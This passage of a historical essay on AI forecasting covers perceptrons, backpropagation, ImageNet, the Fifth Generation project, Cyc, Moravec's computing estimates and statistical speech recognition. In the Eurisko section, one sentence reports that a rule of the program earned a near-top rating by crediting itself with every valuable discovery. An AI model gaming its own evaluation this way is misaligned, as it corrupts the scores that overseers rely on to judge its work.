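Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Both inputs connect to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit's threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. For (1, 1) the output unit's total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off. The output is also correct for the other three input pairs.

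Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins illustrated them with exclusive-or. He wrote that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT carried the analysis much further in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights in which each intermediate unit takes only part of the image as input. Without that restriction, the question of what a perceptron can compute is trivial, because a single unit could take the whole image as input and compute the answer. They proved that a perceptron can compute whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit takes the whole image as input. Exclusive-or is the same problem with two points.

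They also proved that to tell whether a figure is in one piece, the units must take input from more and more points as the image grows. For an image of 100 by 100 points, some units would each need input from many hundreds of points. They gave a simplified proof, similar to the argument about exclusive-or, for machines whose units each cover only a small round patch. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. A certain change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. Either change alone must push the total over the threshold. No unit covers both ends, so the two changes together push the total higher still, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as one piece.

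These proofs still hold, but they cover only machines with a single adjustable layer. Minsky and Papert wrote just a few sentences about networks with more layers. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over, and reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They also called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and said that someone might yet discover "some powerful convergence theorem".

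Minsky and Papert deserve some credit for hedging, but their judgement was wrong. They had little evidence for it except that nobody had yet found a good way to train such networks, and Kahneman and Lovallo later called this kind of reasoning a serious error. Minsky and Papert also seem to have expected that fruitful learning would require a guarantee like Rosenblatt's, but the method that eventually worked has none.

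David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a perceptron's failure to do so was no defect in a model of human perception. His reply was fair as psychology but weak as engineering, because an ordinary computer program can count dots easily. Block argued more convincingly that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the finished structure.

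### Whether the book caused the decline

Two of the three American projects that Olazaran studied most closely in his thesis had left neural networks by about 1966, before *Perceptrons* was published in 1969. These dates don't fit well with the popular account, in which *Perceptrons* ended research on neural networks for more than a decade.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University invented its own learning rule for single-layer networks in 1960 but could not extend it to several adjustable layers. Widrow recalled, in roughly these words, "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." He turned to antennas that learned to ignore interference, for which the single-layer rule worked very well. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's group had the same problem and was running out of money. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach it symbolic programming and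 began building a robot.

Only Rosenblatt continued, and he too was short of money before the book came out. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding well before 1969. Growth in American research funding had also slowed from about 1965. This made funding harder for everyone to get, but it can't explain why neural networks did so much worse than symbolic AI, which had the support of the Defense Department's research agency.

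Minsky's influence predated the book. He had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, published some of his criticisms in 1961, and consulted for the Stanford Research Institute. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that part of the drive came from seeing money and effort go to misguided applications of neural networks. He also conceded that people had read the book as proving far more than it did.

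Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes that reading to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters by then had the funding and the authority. That explains well why people took theorems about single-layer networks as a verdict on all neural networks. But he also claims that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically compelling. That is hard to accept, because the theorems were sound and his own interviews show that capable people who wanted multilayer networks to work had spent years failing to train them.

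The interviews date from about 1989, when neural networks were back in fashion and it would have been easy to blame Minsky for their earlier decline. Widrow and Rosen mostly blamed the training problem, which makes their accounts more believable. *Perceptrons* came too late to start the decline. It probably discouraged newcomers in the 1970s, but the main evidence for this is Minsky's boast in 1981 that it had "put a stop to" papers on perceptrons.

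### Backpropagation and a second loss of interest

Multilayer networks were hard to train because nobody could tell which hidden connections had caused a wrong answer. With a hard threshold, a slight change to one weight usually leaves the output unchanged, which gives no indication of which way to adjust the weight. Backpropagation replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, so every small change in a weight slightly changes the error, and calculus gives the size and direction of that change.

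The network computes an output from an example, and the program compares it with the correct output. The program then works backwards through the layers, calculating how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples.

Take a weight on the connection from an input x to a hidden unit, which feeds the output unit through a second weight v. If the error is half the squared difference between output and target, its slope for the first weight is

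(output − target) × a × v × b × x

where a and b are the slopes of the curves in the output unit and the hidden unit. Suppose the output is 0.4, the target is 1, v is 0.5 and x is 1. With the S-shaped curve then in common use, a is 0.24, and b is 0.25 if the hidden unit is halfway up its curve. The result is −0.6 × 0.24 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 1 = −0.018. It is negative, so raising the weight would reduce the error, and the program raises it slightly.

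Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his doctoral thesis in 1974, only five years after *Perceptrons*, but few people noticed. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known with an article in *Nature* in 1986.

Papert pointed out that a network in the movement's best-known book had needed 2,232 training cycles to learn exclusive-or. He thought the talk of powerful new mechanisms was "seriously exaggerated" and did not expect either neural networks or symbolic programs to win in the end. That forecast looks wrong now that neural networks do much of what both camps had hoped to achieve. Papert seems to have inferred too much from slow learning on a tiny problem, which revealed little about how the method would perform on a large one. The founders of symbolic AI had made the opposite mistake when success on small problems led them to be too optimistic.

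Its first prominent success was reading handwritten digits. Researchers at Bell Labs, including Yann LeCun and later Yoshua Bengio, trained networks on examples from the US Postal Service. In 1996 NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines, according to *Between the Booms*, a history of AI in the 1990s and 2000s in Communications of the ACM.

Accounts differ on when enthusiasm for neural networks faded. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes them as out of academic fashion by the 1990s. A historian writing in Communications of the ACM, who was a student in Manchester at the time, recalls that computer scientists found them new and exciting in the mid-1990s. In both accounts, neural networks did not take off until much later.

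One reason was a shortage of data, since few tasks had anything like the Postal Service's supply of labelled examples. Another was that the earliest layers of a network with many layers hardly learned. In the formula above, each additional layer multiplies the correction by another slope of the S-shaped curve, which is never more than 0.25. If the weights are around 1, five more layers shrink the correction at least a thousandfold.

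In 1995, researchers who wanted programs to learn from data did not need neural networks, because other methods were also doing well. In speech recognition, IBM had replaced hand-written grammar with the probabilities of one word following another, estimated from a huge collection of text that included 100 million words of legal documents. Judea Pearl had given AI a rigorous way to reason with probabilities.

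The remaining advocates were fairly specific about what was missing. In a 1998 paper on document recognition, LeCun, Bengio and two colleagues argued that designers should rely more on learning and less on features chosen by hand. They thought cheap, fast computers and large databases were making this practical. In a 2006 *Science* paper on compressing data with deep networks, Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov named three conditions for success: fast enough computers, big enough datasets, and starting weights already close to a good solution. They believed all three now held, the third because of a new technique for training a network one layer at a time before applying backpropagation.

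### The ImageNet result

The 2012 ImageNet competition was the test that convinced most of the field. Entrants had more than a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and had to write a program that could label new ones. The program could name five categories for each photograph, and the judges counted an error if none was right.

Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network now known as AlexNet. It had 650,000 units in several layers and about 60 million weights. The Mark 1 had filled a room with only 512 weights. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on graphics processors, which companies such as Nvidia had developed for video games. These chips suit neural networks because they perform many simple calculations at once. AlexNet's error rate was 15 per cent and the runner-up's was 26 per cent, IEEE Spectrum reports, even though some of the competing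 programs used specialised methods that researchers had refined for years. Almost every entrant used neural networks the next year.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that LeCun had developed. Such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it can recognise a feature in one corner after learning it in another. This largely solves Rosenblatt's problem with the square on the right. But people designed this sharing of weights, which complicates any claim that learning and computing power alone explain the network's success.

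The result supported the advocates' choice of approach and their claims about computers and data, but not their third condition. AlexNet started from random weights, without the layer-by-layer preparation that Hinton had championed. It used a simpler activation function, whose slope is 1 for any active unit, so corrections shrank less as they passed back through the layers.

### What a careful forecaster could have known

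In 1970 a careful reader of *Perceptrons* could have separated the theorems from the guess about multilayer networks. Hawkins had already explained that such networks could compute what single-layer ones could not, so the only doubt was whether they could be trained. Brains were evidence that many-layered networks of some kind can learn, but several good research groups had tried and failed to train artificial ones for about ten years. A sensible reader would have expected little progress in the next decade and left the longer term open.

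Slow computers would have held neural networks back even if someone had discovered backpropagation sooner. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years between 1970 and 2012, it grew about two-million-fold. At that rate, AlexNet's training run, which took roughly a week in 2012, would have taken about 40,000 years on 1970 hardware of the same price. Smaller networks for reading digits might well have arrived some years earlier, but deep learning on the scale of AlexNet could not have.

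By 1995 a forecaster knew of a training method for neural networks and a nearly commercial product. She could also have noticed that IBM's speech researchers, using a different technique, had done better by adding data than by adding linguistic expertise. Few people seem to have applied this outside-view evidence from a neighbouring field to neural networks. The standard AI textbook, first published that year, gave them one chapter out of 27. A forecaster could reasonably have been confident that neural networks would be useful while doubting that they would overtake every rival.

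The evidence was much better by 2010. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students went to Microsoft for a summer project on speech recognition. Within months they matched a system the company had worked on for over a decade, according to an account quoted in Communications of the ACM. Programmers could already use graphics processors for general calculation, and the web supplied enormous numbers of images. Someone who knew all this might reasonably have given even odds that a neural network would win a major image-recognition contest within five years, but hardly anyone could have justified 90 per cent.

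People remember Hinton, LeCun and Bengio because they turned out to be right, so their success doesn't show that forecasters should trust a small group that refuses to give up. Artificial life also had committed advocates, and it faded as a unified field. In a 1996 textbook the philosopher Andy Clark had listed it beside symbolic AI and neural networks as one of the three main approaches to AI, using the term broadly to include programs that evolve and robots that learn by interacting with their surroundings. Rosenblatt was planning a perceptron that could see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971, and anyone listing stubborn researchers a few years later would have put him among the failures.

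Persistence is weak evidence that an approach will succeed, because people who are wrong also persist. Suppose that nine in ten groups with a correct approach keep going for decades, as do six in ten groups with a mistaken one. A forecaster who gave an approach a 5 per cent chance of success should raise that estimate only to about 7 per cent on learning that its advocates had persisted.

Results on new tasks were better evidence. Neural networks learned to recognize digits and then speech before they won at ImageNet, and they improved with more data and faster computers. Artificial life also had successes. The robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks and his students founded a company that sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners, but the methods of artificial life did not spread to other problems in the same way. A forecaster could have compared the two approaches like this in 2010, though the comparison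 is much easier to think of now that the winner is known.

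## Japan's Fifth Generation project and Cyc: two bets on logic and hand-coded knowledge

In the early 1980s, when most AI researchers ignored neural networks, governments and companies were paying for programs that reasoned over stored knowledge. Earlier programs like GPS had failed on problems much larger than puzzles. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, who had helped to build some of the first expert systems, thought this was because they had many ways to search but little knowledge to reason with. He and Douglas Lenat later called this the knowledge principle, which holds that a program performs well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about its subject.

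Both projects assumed that a machine with broad intelligence would need an enormous stock of explicit facts and rules, and a fast way to draw conclusions from them. Engineers on Japan's Fifth Generation project worked mainly on fast inference, while Lenat's team at Cyc worked mainly on the stock of knowledge.

### How an expert system reasons, and where it breaks

An expert system has a list of if-then rules and an inference engine that chains them together. Take an invented medical program with three rules:

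- If the patient has reddish spots, the patient has a rash.
- If the patient has a rash and a temperature above 38°C, the rash comes from an infection.
- If the rash comes from an infection and the patient has had no measles vaccine, the patient has measles.

A doctor asks whether a child has measles. The engine searches for a rule with that conclusion and finds the third. To apply it, the engine must establish that the rash comes from an infection, so it checks the second rule, which leads it to the first. When no rule can supply a fact, the engine prompts the doctor for it. The child has spots and a temperature of 39°C and is unvaccinated, so the engine outputs "measles" and can list the three rules that led to this conclusion.

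Suppose someone describes a rusty car that has been standing in the sun. It has reddish spots, is hotter than 38°C and has not been vaccinated, so the program diagnoses measles. The programmer can add a rule that patients must be alive, but the program will still diagnose measles in a healthy Dalmatian with reddish-brown spots, because a dog's normal temperature is above 38°C. Researchers called this weakness brittleness. The rules work only for the cases their author had in mind, and the program can't detect when a case falls outside them.

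Brittleness matters less when an expert system is used only for a narrow task, which is why a program like R1 could save money by configuring computers. Sales of expert systems slumped in the late 1980s, but the technique survived. According to Communications of the ACM, companies renamed it "business logic" in the 1990s, and rules of this kind also became central to network security.

### Japan's bid for a new generation of computers

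In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference to announce a national project to develop a new generation of computers (*Introduction to the fifth generation*). The project's research institute, ICOT, opened in 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who began with about 40 engineers, all under 35, on loan from computer companies. The project eventually employed around 100 people and cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

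*Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project, outline of plan and results* (Kurozumi, 1991) describes the technical objective as developing "parallel processing and inference technologies" for "knowledge information processing". That phrase suggested great progress in AI without promising any particular performance. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro wrote a report on the project at its start and later quoted the goals he had recorded in it (Shapiro, 1992). ICOT was to produce hardware and software for the major computer applications of the next decade, and to refute the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas by doing original research.

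Fuchi's engineers based their designs on logic programming and chose the language Prolog over Lisp, which American AI researchers preferred. A Prolog programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer searches for a proof. Suppose the facts are that Taro is a parent of Hana and Hana is a parent of Ken, and the rule is that a parent of someone's parent is that person's grandparent. When asked for Ken's grandparents, the computer finds Ken's parent, Hana, then Hana's parent, Taro, and answers "Taro". If Ken has two known parents, two processors can search for each one's parents at the same time. ICOT's engineers therefore hoped that logic programs would run well on machines with many processors, and they built special ones called parallel inference machines.

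In 1984 Fuchi told *Creative Computing* that "the real impact" would be on personal computers rather than mainframes or supercomputers. In the United States, Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck predicted in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that the project would largely succeed, and that America would fall behind in computing unless it made a similar effort.

Fuchi's forecast failed, because the personal computers of the 1990s had ordinary processors and ran ordinary software. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning is harder to score because it was conditional and America did respond. But ICOT's machines never became a commercial threat, so the danger was probably not real.

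ICOT built what it had planned. The closing account from JIPDEC, a Japanese body for promoting computing, describes a prototype parallel inference computer and lists applications in legal reasoning, genetics, chip design and natural language. ICOT's own *Achievements of the FGCS Project* presents successful trials as proof that the basic technology worked. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, circulated by Kahaner (1993), says more cautiously that the project had met its objectives "to a certain extent" by March 1992.

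Foreign researchers also evaluated the project in June 1992. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software, and for the "enormous gains" from parallelism. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, reported that most foreign observers saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. He thought the subtler success was a generation of well-trained computer scientists who had learned to work across companies and universities.

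These reviewers were not neutral. Tick had spent a year at ICOT on a visitor's grant. Shapiro described the evaluation workshop as "psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" standing up one after another to praise the project and ask for its extension. The research may still deserve their praise, but that praise is weak evidence of whether the original forecasts were right.

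Tick granted that critics could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors, which got faster every year. If a special machine starts out ten times faster than an ordinary one, and ordinary machines double in speed every two years, the special machine loses its lead in under seven years unless its makers can afford to keep redesigning it. Few customers were buying machines for logic programs.

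Parallel hardware could also do little about the combinatorial explosion. The planners could have worked out in 1981 that even a thousand processors sharing the work perfectly would let a program search only a few steps deeper.

### From Eurisko to Cyc

American computer companies had formed a research consortium, MCC, in response to the Japanese project, and Lenat began Cyc there in 1984. His reasons came from two earlier programs. The first, AM, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but then stopped finding interesting new concepts.

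Lenat thought AM's rules could take it no further, so he wrote Eurisko, which could also invent and revise rules. In 1981 he entered it in a tournament for a space-battle game in which each player designed a fleet on a fixed budget. Most players brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons, and it won. Lenat credited the victory 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to the program, since every morning he removed bad rules and added better ones. One of Eurisko's own rules had received nearly the highest possible rating by listing itself as a discoverer whenever a valuable idea turned up.

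Eurisko eventually stopped making new discoveries too. Lenat concluded that people avoid this because they can draw on general knowledge and find analogies in distant subjects, as when a doctor thinks of an infection as an enemy to surround. He told WIRED (*CYC-O*, 1994) that around 1983 he noticed nearly every subfield of AI hitting "the same brick wall", a lack of common sense.

This was a lot to infer from two programs. Lenat didn't publish the source code of either, so other researchers couldn't check why they had stopped. He had also given another explanation, that small changes to a program in Lisp, the language AM used, often produce sensible mathematics, while small changes to a rule of thumb usually produce nonsense. He doesn't seem to have tested whether more general knowledge would have kept Eurisko going longer.

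### How Lenat's team encoded common sense

Lenat's team wrote down the knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) gives examples such as "You have to be awake to eat" and the fact that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The team stored these statements in a formal language based on logic, which could also express beliefs, wishes and statements about other statements.

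Representing even a simple sentence required awkward choices. If a programmer represents "John gave Mary a book" as a relation between John, Mary and the book, there is no place to add that it happened last August. Cyc instead represents the giving itself as an object, with a giver, a receiver, a gift and any number of other details.

Most of Cyc's statements hold only by default. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, but heart surgery is an exception. The team therefore assigned every statement to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, so that "you cannot see anything" could be true in total darkness without contradicting the statement about noses. At first they also gave each statement a number for its certainty, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Later versions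 of Cyc instead compared arguments for and against a conclusion.

General rules saved some work. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and one rule that two occupations are normally unrelated replaced a million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons". But the old brittleness kept returning. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it had melted, because bronze remains bronze when it melts and nobody had entered a rule that a statue has to keep its shape.

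### Lenat's forecasts

Lenat expected the hand-coding to be temporary and compared it to priming a pump. He thought that once Cyc knew enough, it would understand ordinary text and learn by reading, and that it would later make discoveries through its own experiments. He and his colleagues gave unusually definite numbers and dates, so their forecasts are easier to score than most.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
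|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The team would encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, and the work would take about 150 person-years | The team gave up encoding articles and turned to background knowledge |
| 1991 | Cyc would reach 10 million facts in 1994 or 1995, and reading would then be quicker than entry by hand | Cyc had about one million hand-coded statements in 1995 |
| 1995 | Hopes for learning and language understanding within ten years were "very high" | In a 2006 trial of automatic reading, about half of the resulting statements were correct |
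| 2001 | Cyc would know 100 million things by 2007, and everything that humanity knew by 2011 | Cyc had about 30 million statements in the early 2020s |

The essayist Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025), estimated that Cyc eventually took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is 13 times the labour planned in 1985, although the team had changed what it was encoding.

In 1995 Lenat recalled that he had begun "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative". If he believed this in 1984, Cyc's failure counts only slightly against his judgement. But nothing in his dated forecasts suggests the odds were so long. He later offered a talk, listed in *What Went Wrong and Why*, on how people are led into false predictions and on his own part in AI falling so far behind schedule.

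### What was wrong with the technical case

Lenat's central error was his claim that there was no alternative to coding knowledge by hand. He argued that a program can learn only what is close to the knowledge it already has, so people must supply the first million facts. His examples included Bar-Hillel's puzzle about the box and the pen, and a sentence about police and demonstrators in which the verb determines whom "they" refers to. He wrote that statistics "do not resolve such questions", but language models trained only on text now resolve them.

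Lenat could have seen some evidence against his view by 1995. Statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in language research by about 1992, according to Communications of the ACM. They didn't yet solve Lenat's puzzles, but they were improving with more data. He still wrote that he had embarked on Cyc because rival methods "would probably never scale up". He had been right to doubt the enthusiasm for machine learning and language understanding in the early 1980s, but he was wrong to treat his judgement of that decade's methods as permanent.

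Cyc's own figures also count against the pump. By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years on a million statements, or roughly 12 minutes each at 2,000 working hours a year. The average over the whole project was about 8 minutes. If each fact had made the next much easier to acquire, the time per statement should have fallen far more. It did fall more sharply after about 2015, perhaps because much of the new material was specialised business knowledge, which is easier to write down than common sense.

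The team needed Cyc to read so that it could acquire common sense with less human labor, but Cyc could not read reliably without already having common sense. When a reading program gets half its statements wrong, a person has to check them all. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in 2023 that people were still checking every rule by hand before it went into Cyc.

General logical inference was also too slow. Lenat's team wrote more than 1,000 specialised inference engines and found that Cyc ran faster with the most general one switched off. By then, ordinary computers were far faster than any available when ICOT opened. Cyc was therefore a reasonable test of whether logic and hand-coded knowledge would produce broad intelligence, and it did not develop such intelligence despite having millions of facts and plenty of computing power.

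### What a base rate would have said

Large planned projects often overrun, and a forecaster in 1984 could have allowed for that. Kahneman's textbook team took three to five times as long as its members had predicted. If Lenat's ten-year schedule stretched by the same factor, Cyc would start learning by reading between 2014 and 2034. These dates are only an illustration, since one textbook is not a base rate. Correcting for overruns gives a forecaster a later date for success but doesn't help them judge whether the idea will work.

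The Fifth Generation project was meant to last about ten years. It lasted eleven and ended with a working prototype, so it doesn't fit the planning fallacy. A forecaster who expected the usual delays would have been too pessimistic about the schedule and could still have expected far too much of the product.

The choice of reference class mattered more. Much of the American alarm rested on Japan's recent success with cars and memory chips, which was an outside-view argument of a sort. But in those industries Japanese companies had improved existing products that already had buyers, whereas MITI had set up the Fifth Generation project to do something original. Earlier attempts to build general AI were a closer match, and the machine translation research that the US government had funded and then abandoned was a discouraging example. A sensible forecast in 1982 would have been that ICOT would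 probably produce trained people, papers and prototypes, but probably not change what most people used computers for.

### What Cyc's defenders say

Cyc's defenders point out that it can show its reasoning. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that helped to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and Cyc was supposed to return suitable patients with a chain of logical reasons for each. Such a chain makes mistakes easier to find, which is an advantage over a language model, whose stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. But valid logic can still start from a false rule, as the example of the car with measles shows.

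They also point to paying customers. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed in 1995 to continue the work, stayed in business for decades without debt. Lenat said that the Cleveland project needed about 120,000 new statements, but that 95 per cent of the statements Cyc used to answer the project's queries were already in its knowledge base. If so, Cyc's general knowledge was useful to the project. Some former employees doubted this and suspected that much of the success came from solutions that programmers had built by hand for each customer. Ernest Davis and Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. The lack of one may help explain how Hanson could call Cyc promising in 2008 while Yudkowsky dismissed it.

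Lenat died in August 2023. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admitted that he had never managed to use it. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI* reports that late in his life, Lenat proposed combining Cyc with language models. He and Marcus suggested that a language model could translate text into Cyc's formal language, and that Cyc could check the model's answers.

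This was only partly a retreat, since Lenat had guessed in 1995 that most applications would eventually combine Cyc with other methods, including neural networks. But he had expected Cyc's knowledge to make reading possible, and in the 2023 proposal a neural network that had learned without Cyc would do the reading. Cyc might still be useful for checking a language model's answers. Someone could test this by giving a model the same questions with and without Cyc, using questions chosen by outsiders.

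## Forecasts that general methods and more computing power would win

Unlike Lenat, who thought AI had stalled because programs lacked knowledge, the roboticist Hans Moravec thought computers were too slow. As a graduate student at Stanford in the early 1970s, he worked on programs that judged distance from pairs of camera images, and the laboratory's PDP-10 computer was far too slow to do even this as fast as an eye. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser, John McCarthy, believed existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

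### Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that the human brain had about as much computing power as a million PDP-10 computers. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, for a total of 40 trillion changes a second. By a similar measure, a PDP-10 could make at most 27 million. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", comparing AI to early aviation, in which inventors with weak engines had struggled to get off the ground.

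The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected microprocessors to speed this up, with prices falling a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars already bought about a thousand small machines, each nearly as fast as a PDP-10, so by his forecast the same sum would buy the equivalent of a million of them by 1986.

He was badly wrong about the price, which his 1976 paper put at a million dollars. By his own later figures, a typical research workstation of the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and was roughly as fast as a PDP-10. A million of them would have cost $10 billion, ten thousand times his forecast. That comparison is a little harsh, because the 1976 figure covered only parts bought in bulk. In 2004 he remembered making a much higher estimate, which he dated to 1974, of a few billion dollars and an effort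 on the scale of the Apollo programme.

For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he started again from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood what it does and had written robot-vision programs that do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out a revised version of the calculation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. That makes

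1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

| Year of estimate | Operations a second to match the brain | Price of the machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 1 trillion | $1 million | About 1986 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
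| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 2020s |

The estimate rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998 mainly because Moravec switched from comparing numbers of neurons to comparing volumes. Even a tenfold error moves the forecast date by only a little more than three years if computers double in speed for the same price every year, as he thought they were doing in the late 1990s.

He also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the estimated power when it beat Kasparov, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check is weak because he gave no independent reason for that fraction.

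Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast was close. A graphics processor that Nvidia began selling in 2022 for about $1,600 does roughly 80 trillion simple calculations a second, though only when it can do many of them at once. Moravec also expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful, to train programs that cheap machines would then run. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train. At Moravec's figure of 100 trillion calculations a second, a machine would need about a century to train it, and his factory computer about five weeks.

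It is still unknown whether 100 trillion operations a second is enough for human-level intelligence, because that also depends on the program. Moravec left the question of the program mostly open in 1976, saying that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned note in McCarthy's files, calls this "simply false". By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could completely process one image in about 160,000 seconds (under two days), and he had already used several times that much computer time. If the brute-force solution existed, he could have shown it working slowly.

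Such a demonstration was a good way to tell a shortage of computing power from a shortage of ideas, but Moravec had none. The note's writer doubted that the ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times more power. But he also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, and nobody has come close to showing that.

By 1998 Moravec was saying more about method, and he expected learning to matter more as computers got faster. His example was programs that read printed text. When computers ran at about 10 million instructions a second, these programs relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared when computers reached 100 million.

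He also answered researchers who expected centuries more of slow progress after seeing fifty years of it. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines instead of faster ones, so their programs still ran at about a million instructions a second. In his view, those decades showed what AI could do with the computing power of an insect. This is a respectable way to reject a base rate, because he pointed to something measurable that was about to change.

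### Pierce, Jelinek and speech recognition

John Pierce of Bell Labs, whom Minsky had failed to win over in 1961, chaired the committee that reported against machine translation in 1966. In 1969 he published a letter dismissing speech recognition too. One program could by then recognise about 100 words with 95 per cent accuracy. Pierce argued that people don't recognise speech sound by sound. On a noisy train, a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't, because the native speaker guesses better. He concluded that a general dictation machine was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He also complained that researchers were having experiences rather than doing experiments. According to Furui's *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech research for several years.

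IBM started its own speech group in 1972 because it worried that computers would soon be as powerful as customers needed, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power (Jelinek, 2009, *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*). Frederick Jelinek, who soon took over the group, had spent the previous ten years on information theory. Only four of the group's early members knew anything about speech.

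His group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. Given a recorded sound A, the program looks for the string of words W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W).

P(A | W) is the probability that someone saying the words W would produce the sound A. P(W) is the probability that anyone would say those words, and IBM called a model of this probability a "language model".

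Suppose the program has recognised "the cargo" and the next word could be "ship" or "sheep". The sound fits "sheep" better, at 0.6 against 0.4, but in the training text "ship" follows "the cargo" 30 times in 100 and "sheep" never does. Multiplying the sound score by the word frequency gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for "ship" and 0.6 × 0 = 0 for "sheep", so the program chooses "ship". That zero also means it could never recognise "the cargo sheep", even if someone said it clearly. The group therefore blended the counts for three words in a row with counts for pairs and single words.

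Pierce was right that a machine needs some idea of what people are likely to say, but he wrongly assumed that only something like a native speaker's intelligence could supply it. Counting three-word sequences provided enough for a useful program, and it required text and computing power rather than an understanding of English.

Jelinek famously said that each time he fired a linguist, his recogniser improved. The National Academy of Engineering's *Frederick Jelinek 1932-2010* (2011) repeats the remark as an example of his humour. He was less dismissive of linguistics in his own account. He and his colleagues felt "sure" that a grammatical model would beat their crude word counts, and in 1987 they commissioned a large collection of hand-analysed English sentences to build such a model. They still wanted the program to learn the grammar from data, and they preferred many sentences analysed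 by ordinary native speakers to fewer analysed by experts.

### How shared tests changed opinion

In 1988 the IBM group proposed translating text the same way. The group treated a French sentence as an English one that had passed through a noisy channel, and searched for the English sentence most likely to have produced it. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages, as training data.

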